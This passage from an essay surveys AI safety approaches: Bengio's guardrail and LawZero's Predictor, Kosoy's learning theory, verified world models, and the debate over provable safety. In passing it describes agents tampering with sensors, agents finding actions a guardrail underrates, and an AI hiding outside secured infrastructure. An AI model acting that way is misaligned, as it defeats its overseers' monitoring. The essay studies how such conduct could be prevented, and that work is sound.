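The same paper considers an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. Under one theory, the record shows harm whenever harm occurs, and under another it shows only what the sensors report. The two theories fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensors, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

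With a realistic number of theories, a network would have to estimate their weights, and none of these bounds covers the network's errors. Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error. Giving weight to a false theory mostly makes the system too cautious. Small errors in the weights can be measured and allowed for. The serious danger is that the network gives almost no weight to a plausible theory, because sampling from the network will then hardly ever produce that theory and so won't reveal the mistake. A small approximation gap doesn't rule this out, since the gap can be concentrated in rare environments.

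Bengio's remedies include searching deliberately for neglected theories and making sure the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. He expects the errors to shrink towards zero with more computation. But convergence in the limit doesn't establish how large a particular network's errors are. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates.

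### LawZero's Predictor

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop this approach. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains LawZero's most detailed safety argument so far.

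The central network, called the Predictor, gives the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe", so that it can learn to explain what people write without adopting their claims or goals. Ordinary code decides when to call the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

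Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a panic that makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, they could train a network to cause bank failures. Under this proposal, each training run uses a fixed dataset, and outcomes observed later can only enter a future dataset as ordinary observations.

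The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified kind of harm despite the guardrail. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of loss when the weights are random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

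The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, because the dangerous share after training is at most C × R at each level of loss, so the average over all levels is too. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion, but nobody has measured R or C for a real network.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. If such harm took 40 underestimates of risk, and a random network made each one independently with probability 1/2, R would be about one in a trillion. But a network's errors are not independent. In the one-unit network from the first section, lowering b reduces the predicted probability in all eight contexts at once, and a large network might likewise underestimate many risks for a single reason. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small, because training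 does not directly favour dangerous networks. This claim is plausible, but it depends on which weights gradient descent finds, and no existing theorem can establish it for a large network.

Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee is relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior. If the data don't reveal a danger, even an exact copy of that posterior will miss it. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes caused by limited data or computation, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the Predictor.

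Bengio and colleagues don't present a working system. They list requirements for the program that would label the training data but don't provide the program, and they haven't tested whether the method would preserve the abilities of current language models. According to TRT World, LawZero planned to demonstrate its methods on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-scale version. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* quoted Bengio as increasingly confident that this could succeed within a reasonable time.

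### Learning guarantees first

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks researchers need a better theory of learning before they can know what to require of a network. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to define what it means for an agent to learn well and pursue the right goals, and then to prove bounds on the agent's regret.

One obstacle is that the real environment may be more complex than any candidate the learner can consider. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, but the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated to model. Every candidate in an ordinary Bayesian mixture must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a candidate can instead be a set of environments, such as all those whose even bits are 0. The learner judges each choice by its worst expected result within the set. It can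 then have a guarantee about the even bits without knowing anything about the odd ones.

Another obstacle is that some mistakes are irreversible, so an agent can't learn about them by trial and error. Kosoy has studied agents that can hand a decision to an adviser, assuming that the adviser avoids such mistakes. Results like these concern idealised learners. A neural network could replace one only if somebody proved that training gives it the required guarantee, and nobody has proved this for large networks.

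### World models that agents learn and check

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining learning and verification from the start. In the paper's example, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse. A network learns a simplified model of the warehouse, and a model checker tests whether the robot's strategy avoids collisions in that model. The system would have to certify that the strategy meets its specification in the model, and also limit how much the model differs from the real warehouse.

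Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model may predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe because no forklift has appeared there yet. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data. If the warehouse changes, a language model would write a new world model as a short program and revise it when the model checker finds conflicts with the specification. Only further observations, however, can show whether the program matches the warehouse.

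Some parts of the system already exist. Researchers have trained world models with measurable errors and developed methods that accept a new strategy only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. But Delgrange notes that the error estimates are usually very cautious and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. A robot that changes its strategy will visit new places, so neither assumption is safe. Delgrange presents the complete system as a research agenda.

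### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a proof about a physical system applies only to a model of that system. Critics argue that nobody will soon have a good enough model for the most serious dangers.

Their examples come from engineering and biology. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but the verification covered faults inside the program, not the physical landing or a defective transistor. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they will never crash. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people seems much harder. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation also needs data about the body's starting state, which nobody can measure in enough detail. Even a perfect proof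 about a machine's design wouldn't show that a particular machine had been built to that design.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that adding a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate. He would rather list the possible threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He develops a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal verification as one method among several.

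Steve Omohundro, a proponent of Guaranteed Safe AI, replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He adds that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules. His immediate aim is narrower than the critics suggest. He wants software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, both with proofs that a specified class of attackers can't break them. Untrusted AI systems could then submit designs with proofs, and a trusted program would check the proofs.

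The point about design is sound, and the pendulum's shield is a small example. The argument from physics is weaker, because knowing the laws doesn't make the calculations feasible. Engineers usually rely on measurements and safety margins rather than deriving everything from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physical laws would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on the state of human cells. Secure infrastructure is a more realistic goal, but it would offer only partial protection. Omohundro agrees that an AI system hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

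Part of the disagreement is about what the proponents promise. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a fixed list requires no model of the human body, but it would miss dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

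### How far caution can replace accuracy

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can include its own uncertainty and allow for more possibilities than will occur. The model of the car doesn't predict the wind, but the proof holds for every wind that shifts by at most 1 per step. To model people, designers could list a range of possible behaviours and require the verifier to prove safety for all of them.

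This is a good answer when a cautious limit is available and still allows the system to act. In the car example, the sensor errors, the wind and the controller's deviation from the formula had to total less than 3. If the designer doubles the wind limit to 2, the permitted deviation falls from 1.25 to 0.25. If the wind limit is above 2.25, the proof fails for every controller.

For some harms, no useful limit is known. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to other computers, and one of those computers has an undiscovered bug that a particular sequence of harmless-looking requests would trigger. A proof that the program can't cause damage needs an accurate model of that computer. A model that allows any request to have any effect would account for the bug, but then only a program that sends no requests could be proved safe.

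Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate enough world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier's model has to cover every plan the system might adopt, while an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan and can correct mistakes along the way. The attacker's model may also exist only in a network's weights, where nobody can audit it.

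Their stronger reply to the charge that the model could be wrong is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Writing those assumptions down lets engineers monitor them while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, a monitor checks whether conditions still match the model and hands control to a backup system if they don't.

### Competing with ordinary machine learning

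Hatfield-Dodds also argues that explicit verified software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He welcomes such software where it performs better, but expects people to keep using networks for many tasks. The shielding experiments in the previous section offer small-scale support for his argument, since the verified programs generally took longer to settle than the shielded networks. His objection applies most directly to Tegmark's plan to extract a network's knowledge into code.

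The other proposals keep the network, so they avoid that objection but have other drawbacks. TRT World quoted Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which could mean training a second model on the scale of the most advanced ones. His Predictor also cannot be trained by rewarding the real-world effects of its answers, whereas developers of AI agents reward successful actions.

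Hatfield-Dodds adds that a system that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A user can run a simple loop of asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor this way. Their design includes a guardrail, but someone who has the Predictor could write their own loop without the guardrail.

Hatfield-Dodds claims that formal tools can't usefully verify a model with billions of weights. The 2026 verification competition is still consistent with this claim, since its largest classifier had 138 million weights. Guaranteed Safe AI can avoid this limit by checking outputs, as long as the specification and world model are adequate.

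### Mathematical questions and forecasts

Much of the dispute is about what people will be able to build, at what cost and how soon. Some mathematical questions remain open, but the critics don't claim to have found an error in the proponents' theorems.

| Question | Type | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a guardrail avoid underestimating harm without blocking most useful actions? | Mathematical | A bound on overcaution, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem |
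| How much can training increase the share of dangerous networks? | Mathematical and experimental | A theorem about gradient descent, or measurements on networks small enough to examine fully |
| Will anyone build adequate models of biology or human behaviour? | Forecast | Models whose stated error limits hold up in new conditions |
| Will AI make formal proofs cheap? | Forecast | The cost of verifying large, ordinary software projects |
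| Will developers accept the costs of verification? | Forecast | Verified systems that succeed commercially, or laws that require them |

In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The Lean proofs that accompanied Astra's solutions to open problems suggest that this forecast was about right, although people helped to formalise the proofs. But the critics had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. They expected the bottlenecks to be modelling and specification, which better theorem provers don't remove.

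The critics also think that by the time an AI system can supply the missing models, it may itself be the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a theorem-proving system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world. This could make proofs easier to produce without creating a dangerous system, but it would also prevent the system from building models of biology or society. Bengio wants more time. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he has called on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI systems.
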